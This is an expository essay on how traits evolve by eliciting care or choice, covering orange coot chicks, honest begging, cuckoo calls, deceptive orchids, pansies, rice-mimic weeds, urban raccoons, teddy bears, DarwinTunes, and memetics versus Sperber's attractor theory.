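Belyaev bred foxes for tameness by methodical selection. Tameness is a care-eliciting trait in a fairly literal sense, because people kept and bred the foxes that tolerated being handled. The foxes' white patches are more interesting for explaining dogs, since supposedly nobody was selecting for them, but the evidence about them is also the weakest.

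Gervasi and Schiestl set the rules for reproduction but let the bees, which were only looking for food, choose the plants. Their experiment provides evidence for all four links between a response and a trait, which no study of dogs' eyebrows comes close to doing. Bees preferred some plants, those plants left more offspring, the offspring inherited the differences, and the hand-pollinated plants did not change in the same way.

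Much of the difference is practical. This strain of *Brassica* goes from seed to seed in about two months and fits in a greenhouse, so researchers can keep three lines per treatment. Foxes breed once a year and eat a great deal. A future experiment with mammals could still borrow two features of the plant studies. Researchers could keep several tame lines and several unselected ones, and have people score each animal's behaviour without seeing its coat or ears, perhaps from a recording of its movements alone.

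Even that would only test whether appealing looks are a byproduct of tameness. To test whether people's taste can create them, an experiment would need people to choose the animals they like best, with no thought of the breed, and researchers to breed from those animals for many generations. The nearest equivalent is DarwinTunes, an experiment in which listeners did the choosing and the population was made up of short pieces of music.

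## Field studies of chicks, flowers, weeds and city animals

In the greenhouse experiments, researchers set the rules under which bees chose among plants. Outdoors, a preference that is clear in an experiment may matter less than hunger, weather or luck. A few field studies have recorded both what the choosers did and what happened to the organisms that had the trait. The most direct is about birds feeding their own young, which is care in the strict sense.

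### Coots and their orange chicks

American coots are plain water birds, but their chicks hatch with bright orange plumes, a bald orange crown and red bumps on the face. Newly hatched chicks don't mate, so the usual explanation for such ornaments, their effect on mates, can't apply. The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard proposed parental choice as another explanation. If chicks depend on their parents for food, and parents prefer to feed the more ornamented ones, ornaments could spread among chicks much as they do among courting males.

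Lyon, Eadie and Hamilton tested this idea in 1994 by trimming the orange tips from the plumes of half the chicks in each brood. The tips stick out beyond the warm down, so cutting them removes the colour and leaves the insulation, as Lyon explains in *readers wildlife photos 559* (2018). Because chicks that hatch early survive better, the researchers tossed a coin to decide whether to trim the first chick and then alternated. The parents fed the orange chicks far more than their trimmed siblings, and the orange chicks grew faster and survived much better.

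To check whether trimming itself harmed the chicks, by making them cold or harder for their parents to recognise, the researchers trimmed every chick in some broods and none in others. The two kinds of brood did not differ in feeding, growth or survival, so a trimmed chick suffered only if it had orange siblings. Orange plumes therefore did not increase the total amount of food. They only changed who got it, as a strong scent did among the greenhouse plants.

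This is excellent evidence for the first two links, between trait and response and between response and survival. It may also be evidence about the chicks' evolutionary past. Most rails, the family that includes coots, have plain black chicks, and the family tree suggests that ornaments evolved later, so a trimmed chick looks rather like its ancestors. However, the experiment compared extremes, whereas the first orange chicks were probably only slightly orange.

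Smaller, natural differences in colour matter less. In *Extreme offspring ornamentation in American coots is favored by selection within families*, Lyon and Shizuka (2020) measured the colour of 1,431 chicks in British Columbia. About ten days after the last egg hatches, each parent picks a favourite, which gets about 80% of that parent's feeds. Redder chicks were more likely to become favourites, but colour accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Among 332 chicks in 53 broods, colour did not predict survival once the researchers controlled for hatching order.

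The likely reason is timing. About half of all coot chicks die before independence, mostly of starvation in the first ten days. During that period, a parent feeds whichever chick reaches it first, usually an older one because older chicks swim faster. The parents start to drive the older chicks away and favour the youngest survivors only after most of the deaths have happened. Even in the trimming experiment, plumage affected survival only among the later-hatched chicks.

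The red plumes of coot chicks do not seem to serve to trick foster parents. Coots often lay eggs in each other's nests, and if the plumes had that purpose, the chicks from these eggs should be the brightest. They are duller, because a female puts the least pigment in her first eggs, which are the ones she lays in other coots' nests (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). The reddest chicks tend to come from the last eggs.

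Lyon and Shizuka think instead that colour helps parents find the youngest chicks, which need food most. If so, the colour would benefit the parent as well as the chick. When the researchers arranged for broods to hatch at about the same time, redder chicks were no more likely to become favourites, as one would expect if parents use colour only when the chicks differ in age. But Lyon and Shizuka acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the ornaments are so extreme, when a duller colour might work as well.

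Inheritance is the weakest part of this example. If one chick is redder than its sister because it came from a later egg, its extra food doesn't make the next generation redder. In the breeder's equation, that part of the selection differential produces no response. Average colour also differs between mothers, and some of this difference may be genetic. It may also come from diet, because the chicks' colour probably comes from carotenoids, pigments that birds can't make and have to get from food.

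### When begging is honest

The coots' arrangement seems to suit both sides, but parents and young often benefit from different divisions of the food. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers explained why in his theory of parent–offspring conflict. As Vance and Shackelford (2021) put it in *Robert Trivers*, a chick shares all its genes with itself but only about half with a full sibling. A parent is equally related to both. Selection can therefore favour a chick that takes an extra feed whenever

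B > r × C

where B is the gain to that chick, C is the loss to its sibling and r is their relatedness. The parent does better only if B is greater than C.

In an invented example, one feeding would raise a chick's chance of survival by 6 percentage points or its sibling's by 10. The parent would leave more young by feeding the sibling. But genes that make the first chick grab the food can still spread if its gain is more than the sibling's loss multiplied by their relatedness, r. For full siblings r is 0.5, so the gain must be more than 5 points, and 6 is enough. For half-siblings r is 0.25, so the gain only has to be more than 2.5 points.

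Every chick has a reason to exaggerate its need, so it is puzzling that parents respond to begging at all. Begging also uses energy and may attract predators. Godfray argued in *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents* (1991) that the conflict between parents and offspring explains why the young use a signal with these drawbacks.

Suppose an extra feed would raise a hungry chick's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and a well-fed chick's by 3, but begging loudly enough to get it would lower either chick's chance by 5. Begging would then give the hungry chick a net gain of 5 points and the well-fed chick a net loss of 2. Only the hungry chick should beg, so a parent that feeds the loudest chick will usually feed the hungry one. If begging lowered the chance of survival by only 1 point, both chicks would gain from it, and the parent could no longer tell them apart.

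*Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* notes that theorists now put less emphasis on the fitness that honest signallers actually lose. The well-fed chick in the example shows why. It stays quiet because begging would reduce its fitness, and so it loses none.

Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) compared 143 bird species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* and found that, contrary to the model, parents in about a quarter of those studied ignore begging. In good, predictable conditions, chicks in worse condition beg more and get more food. In poor, unpredictable conditions, parents pay less attention to begging and more to size or other signs of quality, and some neglect the small chicks that beg hardest. The same begging could therefore spread in one habitat but not help chicks in another.

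### A cuckoo that calls like a brood

The common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the other eggs or chicks out. It is unrelated to the warblers, so r is zero and the loss to their own young doesn't limit how demanding selection can make it. But it is only one chick, and it needs about as much food as four young warblers.

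Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of young robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, and the parents gave these chicks no more food than the others. The experiment, reported in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested whether the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus, as researchers had long suspected. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural signal that provokes a stronger response than the real thing.

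Size alone doesn't explain how much food warblers bring a cuckoo chick. When Davies, Kilner and Noble replaced a warbler brood with one young blackbird or song thrush, about as big as a cuckoo, the warblers fed it at roughly the rate they would feed a single warbler chick. The researchers then played the calls of a cuckoo or a whole warbler brood through a loudspeaker by the nest, and the parents brought as much food as they would to a cuckoo. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a brood 3.6 times and a cuckoo 5.6 times.

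Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) refined the initial explanation that the cuckoo mimics a brood. In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, they concluded that it instead succeeds by exploiting the way its hosts respond to begging. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring by combining what they see with what they hear, which together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either alone. A cuckoo has only one gaping mouth to display, so it compensates with exaggerated calls. That fits the call rates, since a cuckoo that only matched a brood's calls would still have too few mouths.

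A young warbler would gain less from calling this fast. It would make all the effort itself, but its siblings would eat much of the extra food, whereas a cuckoo gets all of it. Exaggerated calls also don't work on every host. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that they reduced care in a species that the parasite seldom uses.

The warblers have lost their brood and gain nothing from weeks of feeding. Their response to begging persists because in most nests it leads them to feed their own young. A trait can therefore attract a great deal of care without benefiting the animal that gives it, as long as the same response benefits carers often enough in other cases.

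### Orchids that offer nothing

About a third of orchid species attract pollinators without providing food. Darwin confirmed that many orchids have no nectar, but he found it "utterly incredible" that bees would keep visiting them in vain. *On the success of a swindle* (Schiestl, 2005) reviews the evidence that they do. Most of these orchids resemble flowers that offer food. About 400 described species instead attract male insects by imitating females, and a male that tries to mate with the flower carries off its pollen.

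The early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, attracts male bees mainly by scent. Schiestl and others found in 1999 that the active compounds are the same as those in the female bee's sex pheromone. In *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus (2000) then made synthetic versions and offered them to males on dummies. Alkenes drew more approaches and pounces, while alkanes alone worked no better than an odourless dummy. A mixture of the two was the most attractive. The males were evidently responding to the chemicals and did not need a flower that looked like a bee.

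These compounds are also common in the waxy layer that stops plants from drying out, and Schiestl thinks they only later came to attract pollinators. If so, attracting bees may explain why the particular blend spread, but not why plants first made the compounds. The flowers of an Australian orchid, *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*, are larger than the female wasps they imitate and produce up to 100 times as much of the attractive scent. Male wasps prefer larger females and stronger scent, which may explain the exaggeration.

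Male insects learn to avoid individual flowers or places where they have been fooled, and deceptive orchids generally set less fruit than rewarding ones. In one ten-year survey of lady's slipper orchids, only 2% of the flowers set fruit. Bumblebees that find no food in a purple elder-flowered orchid tend to try a yellow one next, and vice versa. This should favour the rarer colour, but a later survey of wild populations found no such advantage.

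Offering no nectar probably benefits orchids in some way, since so many have evolved to do it. One possible benefit is that an insect that finds no nectar leaves quickly and takes the pollen to another plant. When researchers added nectar to a deceptive orchid, bees stayed longer and carried more pollen between flowers of the same plant, which leads to inbreeding. An orchid without nectar may therefore produce fewer but better seeds. Some orchids whose pollinators seldom leave the patch are also deceptive, and the reason for this is less clear.

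The insects may lose chances to mate as well as time. Male wasps avoid areas with *Chiloglottis* flowers, so a wingless female calling from among the orchids may not find a mate. Field experiments suggest that she can attract males again by walking a few metres away. Nobody has established whether this behaviour evolved in response to orchids.

### Pansies with fewer insects

If attractive flowers persist because insects visit them, they should become less attractive when the insects disappear and the plants can reproduce without them. A study of field pansies near Paris tested this prediction using old seed.

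Acoca-Pidolle, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Ongoing convergent evolution of a selfing syndrome threatens plant–pollinator interactions*, compared plants from seed that botanists had stored in the 1990s and 2000s with plants from the same four places in 2021. Because age alone can change how seeds grow, the researchers first raised a "refresher" generation from both sets of seed, then measured its offspring side by side in the same conditions.

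The modern flowers were 10% smaller and produced 20% less nectar, according to Acoca-Pidolle's summary, *Flowers are letting pollinating insects down*. *Evolutionary Footprint* notes that the leaves and the overall size of the plants had not detectably changed. When the researchers released bumblebees among old and modern pansies in enclosures, the bees visited the old ones more, The New York Times (2024) reported.

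The plants had also come to rely more on fertilising themselves, or selfing. The newspaper's figure for the increase, 27 percent, should be 27 percentage points. In *Rapid adaptation of Viola arvensis to pollinator declines* (2024), the biologist John Kelly gives average selfing rates of 0.54 for the old populations and 0.82 for the new ones, a relative increase of about half.

Kelly considers several other explanations. Selfing causes inbreeding, which can shrink flowers directly, but the researchers estimated this effect and found it much too small to explain the change. Genetic drift is unlikely to have pushed all four populations in the same direction, and three of the four had not lost genetic variety, as they would have after a population crash. Both sets of plants grew in the same conditions, so the differences are also inherited. This is better evidence of evolution than we have for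 any of the dog traits.

The cause of the change is less certain than the change itself, because the researchers had no record of how many insects visited these four fields over the decades. They infer a decline from surveys elsewhere in Europe, including one showing that flying insect biomass in German nature reserves fell by more than 75% in about 30 years. Something else about modern farmland may also have favoured selfing. But the bees' preference for the old flowers and the rise in selfing fit a loss of pollinators well, and the plants pollinated by hoverflies in the greenhouse changed in a similar way.

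When insects become scarce, plants that depend on pollen from others may evolve showier flowers rather than duller ones, because competing for the remaining visits may become more worthwhile. Kelly mentions some populations of morning glories that evolved larger flowers and greater rewards over nine years. In pansies, the decline in insects and nectar may reinforce itself, since flowers with less nectar leave insects with less to eat.

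### Weeds that look like rice

Farmers can also favour a plant by trying to get rid of it. In Chinese rice paddies, people have long weeded by hand, which requires telling the weeds apart from the rice. Ordinary barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and often has red stems, but one form grows upright with green stems and closely resembles rice as a seedling.

WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* describes a genetic study in which researchers estimate that this form evolved from ordinary barnyard grass in the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago. The human population there was growing then, and a fast-maturing rice from Southeast Asia allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have been weeding more intensively. The researchers found signs of selection in regions of the genome with 87 genes that may affect plant shape, including one that controls how far the stems lean.

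This works even if weeders miss few plants. If they pull up 90% of the ordinary grass and 80% of the grass that looks like rice, the imitators survive at twice the rate. If every survivor then sets the same number of seeds and the offspring resemble their parents, imitators that start as one plant in a thousand will make up about half the weeds after ten generations.

Farmers unconsciously selected the imitators by removing the other weeds. The imitators then benefited from the water and space meant for the rice. More careful weeding could make the resemblance closer, so the farmers, like the hunters who made deer harder to find, worked against their own wishes.

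The evidence that weeding caused the resemblance is mostly circumstantial. Upright growth might help a plant reach the light in a crowded paddy, and the imitators' ancestors went through a genetic bottleneck, so chance may have played some part. But the resemblance is close at the seedling stage, when it would save a plant from a weeder. The imitators have also never become widespread in the main rice region of the United States, where farmers rely on machines. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, suspects this is because nobody there looks at individual plants, though the two regions differ in many other ways.

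*Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of the researchers, helps address another worry, that the weeds might look like rice only because of where they grow. The team planted more than 800 samples from across China in one experimental paddy, with three copies of each, and repeated the work with about 250 the next year. The account also discusses whether herbicides, which kill weeds whatever they look like, are now undoing the resemblance. Checking this would be a useful test, much like the one on pansies, because the weeds would still be growing among rice but people would no longer be choosing which plants to pull by their appearance.

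### Raccoons in the city

City raccoons raid bins, sleep near houses and have faces that many people find charming. Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons (Procyon lotor)*, found that city raccoons' snouts were 3.56% shorter than those of rural raccoons. Biologists associate shorter snouts with domestication. The researchers didn't test whether people have been favouring babyish raccoons, nor did they propose this.

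The study began with 105,722 photographs that members of the public had uploaded to iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife. Keeping one photograph per contributor left 19,495. Only 249 of these showed a whole head clearly enough in profile, and only 38 of those came from rural counties. The main result is based on 172 photographs from 2020 to 2024.

Photographs have no scale, so the researchers divided the distance from nose to eye by the distance from nose to ear. The difference between urban and rural raccoons was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). In the model used for that test, which adjusts for climate and latitude, the difference was closer to 2.8% than to 3.56%. All the factors in the model together explained about 5% of the variation in snout length. When the researchers measured the same 13 photographs to check their consistency, their agreement was moderate, at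 68%. They also classed any county in a metropolitan area as urban, which could include woodland outside a city.

Even a perfectly measured difference would not show that city raccoons inherit shorter snouts. Young mammals often have shorter faces than adults, and the researchers did not select photographs by age, so a higher share of young animals in the urban pictures could produce the same result. Softer food from bins might also affect how a jaw grows. Researchers can test for inherited change in pansies by growing seed stored for 20 years beside its descendants, but they cannot run this test with photographs of raccoons.

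The photographs also don't show who fed, chased or ignored each animal. Apostolov and colleagues think that city life favours raccoons that are less afraid of people, because a raccoon that flees at every noise gets less food from bins. They expect shorter snouts to follow as a byproduct, through the neural crest cells that Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch proposed as the link between tameness and looks. On this account, people's preferences are irrelevant, because even a householder who hates raccoons feeds the bold ones by leaving a bin open.

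Other city animals show similar changes, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the change in raccoons. Parsons, Rigg and colleagues (2020), in *Skull morphology diverges between urban and rural populations of red foxes*, measured actual skulls and found that London foxes tended to have shorter, wider muzzles than foxes from the surrounding area. In a Swiss barn, white patches and shorter heads became more common in wild mice over generations. None of these studies recorded whether people preferred the animals with shorter faces. Foxes and mice that live on what people leave behind may share a diet as well as a tolerance of people.

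Raising city and country raccoons from birth on the same food would show whether the difference in snout length is inherited. To separate the effect of tolerating people from that of appealing to them, researchers would also have to observe whether people who put out food favour raccoons with short snouts or feed any that don't run away.

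## Toys, tunes and stories: records and experiments on culture

Teddy bears don't reproduce, but their faces can still change over the years because manufacturers make more of the bears that sell. The four links between a response and a trait apply to them too, with copying in place of genes. Bears are easier to study than raccoons or wolves in that an old bear keeps its original face, and somebody often knows when it was made. They are also harder to study, because a toymaker can see which bears people like and change the next design to suit them, while a plant can't see which flowers bees like.

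### Ideas that spread because people copy them

Richard Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that culture evolves through units he called memes. *Memetics does provide a useful way*, an article on the website of the psychologist Susan Blackmore, summarises the argument. Memes have heredity because people copy them from one another. They vary because people misremember things and combine what they have heard. They undergo selection because people choose what to copy and from whom.

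So a meme can spread without doing anybody any good. It only needs people to copy it, and they may hum a tune just because they can't get it out of their heads. Daniel Dennett's *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, his remarks on a workshop he convened in Santa Fe in 2014, reports that the participants agreed that some cultural features will persist even though they don't help people to survive or reproduce, or even make it harder. People also benefit from customs and techniques that none of them fully understands. Whether or not a meme helps people, it has no aims, and any reason for its spread is as free-floating as the reason for a flower's colour.

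Dennett also regrets that "meme" has come to mean anything that spreads quickly online, whether someone designed it to spread or it got that way through copying and choice. It can be hard to tell which of these happened, as with teddy bears.

### Eighty years of teddy bears

Hinde and Barden (1985), in *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, measured photographs of bears from an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. For each bear, they divided the distance from the eyes to the top of the head by the distance from the eyes to the bottom of the head. A ratio above 1 means the eyes are below the middle of the head, as in Lorenz's baby schema. The earliest bear, from 1903, had a low forehead and a long snout.

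Later bears tended to have higher foreheads (the rank correlation between the forehead ratio and the year was 0.52). Their snouts were also shorter relative to their heads (−0.74), though this change seems to have ended by the 1930s. Bears in a Cambridge shop in 1984 varied a good deal, but their median fitted the trend. A Pooh bear had the lowest forehead.

Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025), in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, point out that the original study had only 15 bears. They collected pictures of 250 bears, made by eight manufacturers between the 1900s and the 1980s, and registered three predictions in advance: foreheads should have become higher, eyes larger and heads rounder. Only the first was supported. On average, the eyes moved from above the middle of the face to below it, but the correlation with date was just 0.25. They found no reliable change in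 eye size or head roundness.

They suspect that the museum bears exaggerated the trend, because people tend to keep and exhibit old toys that suit present tastes. Chance could also explain the difference. With 15 bears, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8. The newer sample has a similar selection bias, since its pictures came from collectors' books, auction catalogues and sites such as eBay.

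The eye-size result is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems. Eye size alone seems to matter little for cuteness, as Kawaguchi and Waller noted, so buyers may never have favoured bears with larger eyes. The lack of data on snout length is a bigger problem. Borredon and colleagues measured faces from the front, which doesn't show snout length, so they couldn't retest the strongest of the original trends.

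### Who chooses the bear

Adults usually buy teddy bears for children, so the preferences of either could have shaped the bears' design. Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, tested whether children aged 4, 6 and 8 prefer bears with babylike features, such as a high forehead. The two older groups did, but the 4-year-olds did not. Morris and colleagues concluded that young children were apparently not driving the change toward babylike bears, and suggested that the preference is part of nurturing feelings that develop relatively late. Adult buyers are therefore the most likely choosers, although older children may have had some influence.

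Manzer and Harrington (2002), in *Infantile Features, Human Preferences, and the Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, found no such difference between ages. They made four bears from one sewing pattern, identical except for the snout and forehead, and asked 504 people aged 3 to 58 which of two they liked better. People chose the bear with a short snout and a high forehead in 78% of the pairs that included it, and the bear with neither feature in 25% of the pairs that included that one.

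This conflicts with the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. Seven age groups and six pairings leave about 12 people for each combination, too few to rule out a moderate difference between small children and adults. Research on faces doesn't settle the matter either, as Kawaguchi and Waller report that studies disagree about the age at which children start to prefer babies to adults. But the case for adult buyers depends only partly on what 4-year-olds like, because few 4-year-olds have money and a baby can't ask for a particular bear.

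Manzer and Harrington also asked participants to explain their choices. Participants mentioned the snout 136 times and the forehead only once, yet the forehead affected their choices at least as much. Some said the bear they chose was smiling or looked happier, although all four bears had the same mouth. Buyers could therefore have favoured high foreheads for decades without noticing. That would be unconscious selection in a stronger sense than Darwin's, since Darwin's pointer owner presumably knew what he liked about his dogs.

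Hinde and Barden observe that toymakers know what sells, so new designs are likely to vary in the direction that buyers already favour. Mutations in an animal don't do this. Mickey Mouse is an extreme case, because Disney's artists drew every version on purpose. Stephen Jay Gould compared three drawings of him and found that his head had become more babylike as he changed from a mischievous and rather cruel character into a lovable one. Borredon and colleagues quote Disney's designers as calling forehead height "very important".

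The customers may have changed as well. Borredon and colleagues report some evidence that teddy bears were once mainly collectibles for adults. If so, early makers had less reason to make them cuddly, and some of the change in the bears' faces might reflect a new market rather than a constant taste. Fashion complicates this further, because people who grow up with high-foreheaded bears may come to expect them.

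### Two ways to raise a forehead

The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, separates what buyers do from what makers do. Let z be a bear's forehead ratio, w the number of next year's bears that a maker models on it, and Δz the difference between those bears and the original. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average of w, Cov is the covariance, which is positive if w and z tend to rise together, and E is the average over all this year's bears. The first term measures selection, that is, whether bears with higher foreheads leave more copies. The second measures how far the copies differ from their models.

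Suppose half of a maker's bears have a ratio of 0.8 and half have 1.2, so the average is 1.0. The second kind sells better, so next year the maker produces three of them for every one of the first, without altering either. The new average is (0.8 + 3 × 1.2) / 4 = 1.1, and the whole increase comes from the first term. Now suppose both kinds sell equally well, but a designer who likes high foreheads adds 0.1 to the ratio in every pattern. The average again rises to 1.1, but the whole increase comes from the second term.

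The two collections would show the same trend in a museum, even though buyers' choices changed the bears in the first case and had no effect in the second, unless the designer was responding to them. To tell the two cases apart with certainty, an experiment has to remove the designer.

### Music without a composer

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, describe DarwinTunes, an experiment in which 6,931 people rated short, computer-generated loops of sound. The ratings alone decided which loops reproduced, with no composer anticipating what the listeners wanted.

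Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes the procedure. The program kept a population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long. Each listener heard 20 of them and rated each on a five-point scale that ran from strong dislike to love. The program then paired the ten best and mixed the musical elements of each pair, with some random mutations, to make 20 new loops. These replaced all 20 loops the listener had heard, including the parents. The researchers ran 2,513 such generations, so the program must have produced about 50,000 new loops.

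The researchers had people rate loops from different generations in a separate test, without knowing which were older, because the listeners or their standards might have changed during the experiment and made the original scores hard to compare. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. By then the noise had become something that Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, compared to electronic dance music. He suspected that ravers had done much of the voting, so different voters might have produced a different style.

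Two measurable features, the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm, correlated with appeal and stopped changing at about the same time. The loops had not reached the combination of the two that the researchers estimated people would like best, so the features probably didn't stop changing because the loops were already as pleasant as they could be.

MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation to analyze the plateau and attributed it mostly to a fall in the fidelity of copying. Listeners could still pick out the better loops, but the offspring of those loops were too unlike their parents. Scientific American gives two likely reasons: mixing two loops can break up elements that sound good only together, and random mutations may easily spoil the structures that make music pleasing. Neither does much harm to a loop of noise. In the teddy bear example, if selection adds 0.1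 to the average in each generation and careless copying takes away 0.1, the average stays the same even if people are choosy.

A plateau is therefore weak evidence that choosers have lost interest in a trait. Borredon and colleagues suggest that teddy bears' heads may have stayed equally round because they were already as round as people like. They may be right, but DarwinTunes shows that a trait can also stop improving well before it reaches what people would like best.

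DarwinTunes comes close to unconscious selection. The website invited people to help the music evolve, so some may have voted with later loops in mind, but none of them could have planned a tune by clicking on a five-point scale. The experiment is about as good evidence that taste alone can shape a population as the one in which bumblebees chose among mustard plants. It is weaker evidence about how people make music, because musicians don't alter songs at random.

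### Disgusting stories

People can make a kind of story common in two ways, by passing on some stories and not others or by altering the ones they retell. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe how the psychologists Eriksson and Coultas tried to separate the two in work on disgust, a common ingredient of urban legends.

In one experiment, Eriksson and Coultas passed stories along chains of people. Each person read the previous person's version and wrote down what they remembered for the next. The more disgusting parts were more likely to survive, so the stories became more disgusting. In another experiment, people could not change the stories but could choose whether to read them and whether to pass them on. They favored the disgusting material.

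Acerbi and Mesoudi think that choice had the larger effect. By the end of the chains, the less disgusting material had disappeared completely in the experiment where people could only choose, while some of it survived in the one where they could only retell. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because skipping a dull story removes all of it at once, while forgetting may remove only a sentence. The results also don't show how often people skip stories or forget parts of them when they tell stories to their friends.

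Reposting a message online resembles the second experiment, since one click usually copies it unchanged. Writing a new post after seeing what others shared is more like what a toymaker does. If angry or disgusting posts become more common on a website, counting them won't show whether readers spread the existing ones or writers learned to produce more. It also won't show whether the emotion caused the increase. Posts about a scandal may contain many angry words, but people may share them for the news.

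Here, a trait can attract the person who chooses without benefiting them at all. A disgusting story may be untrue and unpleasant to hear, but its disgusting content meets the definition of a care-eliciting trait as long as it makes people pass the story on.

### Letters that tell people to copy them

Unlike a story, a chain letter includes an instruction to copy it. The instruction usually comes with a promise of good luck for readers who obey and a threat of misfortune for those who don't.

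In an invented example, a chain letter asks each reader to send five copies, and 15% of readers comply. Each letter leads to an average of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 new ones, so a thousand letters dwindle to about 56 after ten rounds. Somebody then adds a paragraph about a man who broke the chain and lost his job, which frightens enough readers to raise compliance to 25%. Each letter now leads to an average of 1.25 new ones, so a thousand letters grow to about 9,300 after ten rounds.

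The person who added the paragraph may have meant it as a sincere warning, a joke, or a calculated attempt to make the letter spread. The motive explains how the new version arose, but thousands of copies exist because the paragraph frightened readers, and they would exist whatever the motive. A calculating writer might also have tried ten other paragraphs that died out within a week. Even a letter that asked for a hundred copies instead of five would die out if fewer than one reader in a hundred obeyed.

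A letter can contain an explicit request, written by someone who meant it, and still owe its success to selection among versions. The request doesn't mean that the letter itself wants anything. Readers don't have to enjoy the letter or gain anything from it, just as reed warblers gain nothing from feeding a cuckoo.

### Rebuilding instead of copying

The cognitive anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that memetics takes copying for granted. In his 2000 chapter *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, he argues that people can produce a series of very similar items, each of which helps to cause the next, without any inheritance. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, mention contagious laughter. One person's laugh triggers another's and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh and was not copying the first.

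Much of culture may lie somewhere between a model that people copy and a trigger that prompts them to produce something themselves. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, students tend to write the correct spelling in their notes, because they rebuild the word from what they already know. If everybody who passes on a word, a tune or a story rebuilds it in a similar way, it will drift towards certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors. These forms can become and stay common even if nobody copies faithfully and no version spreads faster than another.

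Claidière and colleagues illustrate this with the word "data", which came into English from Latin. In their simplified model, each person who says "dar-ta" leads five others to say "dar-ta", and each person who says "day-ta" leads five others to say "day-ta". Neither is better at producing copies of itself. But "day-ta" fits English better, so each "dar-ta" also leads four people to say "day-ta", while a "day-ta" leads only 0.1 people to say "dar-ta":

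| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---:|---:|
| From each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| From each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Even if only one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at first, over 40% do after a single round, and the share eventually settles at 86%. Anyone who looked only at the rise of "day-ta" would probably conclude that people had selected it.

There is good experimental evidence that culture can change in a consistent direction without anyone choosing between rival versions. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study in which the first person in a chain learned random pairings of made-up words and colours, and each later person learned from the previous person's answers. Over 13 steps, the words came to divide up the colours much as real languages do, because the learners made similar mistakes.

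Claidière, Kirby and Sperber apply the objection to DarwinTunes in their letter *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (2012). They argue that the result depends on the assumption that changes between generations are rare and random, whereas people change what they pass on often and in particular directions. "Rare" isn't quite right, since every new loop was a mixture of two others, but the changes were certainly undirected, which is the important part of the objection. The experiment therefore shows what selection can do when nothing else has a direction, but not how much it does when composers are also shaping the music.

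### The memeticists' reply

Dennett suggests that the disagreement may depend partly on how closely one looks. No two tellings of *Cinderella* use the same words, but the stepmother, the ball and the marriage to the prince appear in nearly all of them, much as if people had copied these elements. Acerbi and Mesoudi similarly point out that a plot can be passed on faithfully even when the wording changes.

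Workshop participants also discussed how attractors could help memes evolve. If people correct small deviations towards a few standard forms, those forms will be stable and distinct enough for selection to act on. For example, the students who fix a lecturer's spelling keep the word the same from one notebook to the next. Sperber accepted that a less detailed view may work better for some questions.

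This reply weakens the claim that culture can't evolve by selection, but it doesn't show that selection explains any particular case. "Day-ta" is a stable form, but in the model its success still doesn't come from making more copies of itself. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that the detail matters because people pass on culture mainly through means such as argument, communication and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful copying.

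The theorists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd tried to answer the objection with a mathematical model. As Acerbi and Mesoudi explain it, people in the model have beliefs about the moon that range from 0 (it has feelings and intentions) to 1 (it is a big rock). Beliefs in between are less coherent, so whoever learns one shifts it towards the nearer end. People are also slightly more likely to learn from those near 1. Attraction gathers beliefs at the two ends, and selection through this learning bias then brings everybody to 1, even if the pull towards 0 is much stronger.

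Claidière and Sperber replied that the model assumes selection favours a belief located exactly at one of the attractors. If people preferred to learn from somebody with a mixed view, say 0.6, the population would still end up at 1, which nobody had favoured. The model also assumes that nobody ever escapes from an attractor. If escape is possible, the outcome depends on how strong each force is, which can't be determined from a model alone.

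### Data that would tell them apart

If every version of a story is the same, selection among them can't make the average more disgusting, but retelling can. Researchers could therefore test the effect of retelling by giving everyone in a group the same mild story and seeing whether it changes. They could also start several groups with very different stories, which should become more alike if people mostly rebuild them as they retell them, and stay different for longer if people mostly copy them.

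Useless details can also be evidence of copying. If a misspelling doesn't make a chain letter more frightening but appears in thousands of later letters, its spread is hard to explain unless people copied it. Rebuilding the letter would have removed the misspelling, as it does in students' notes.

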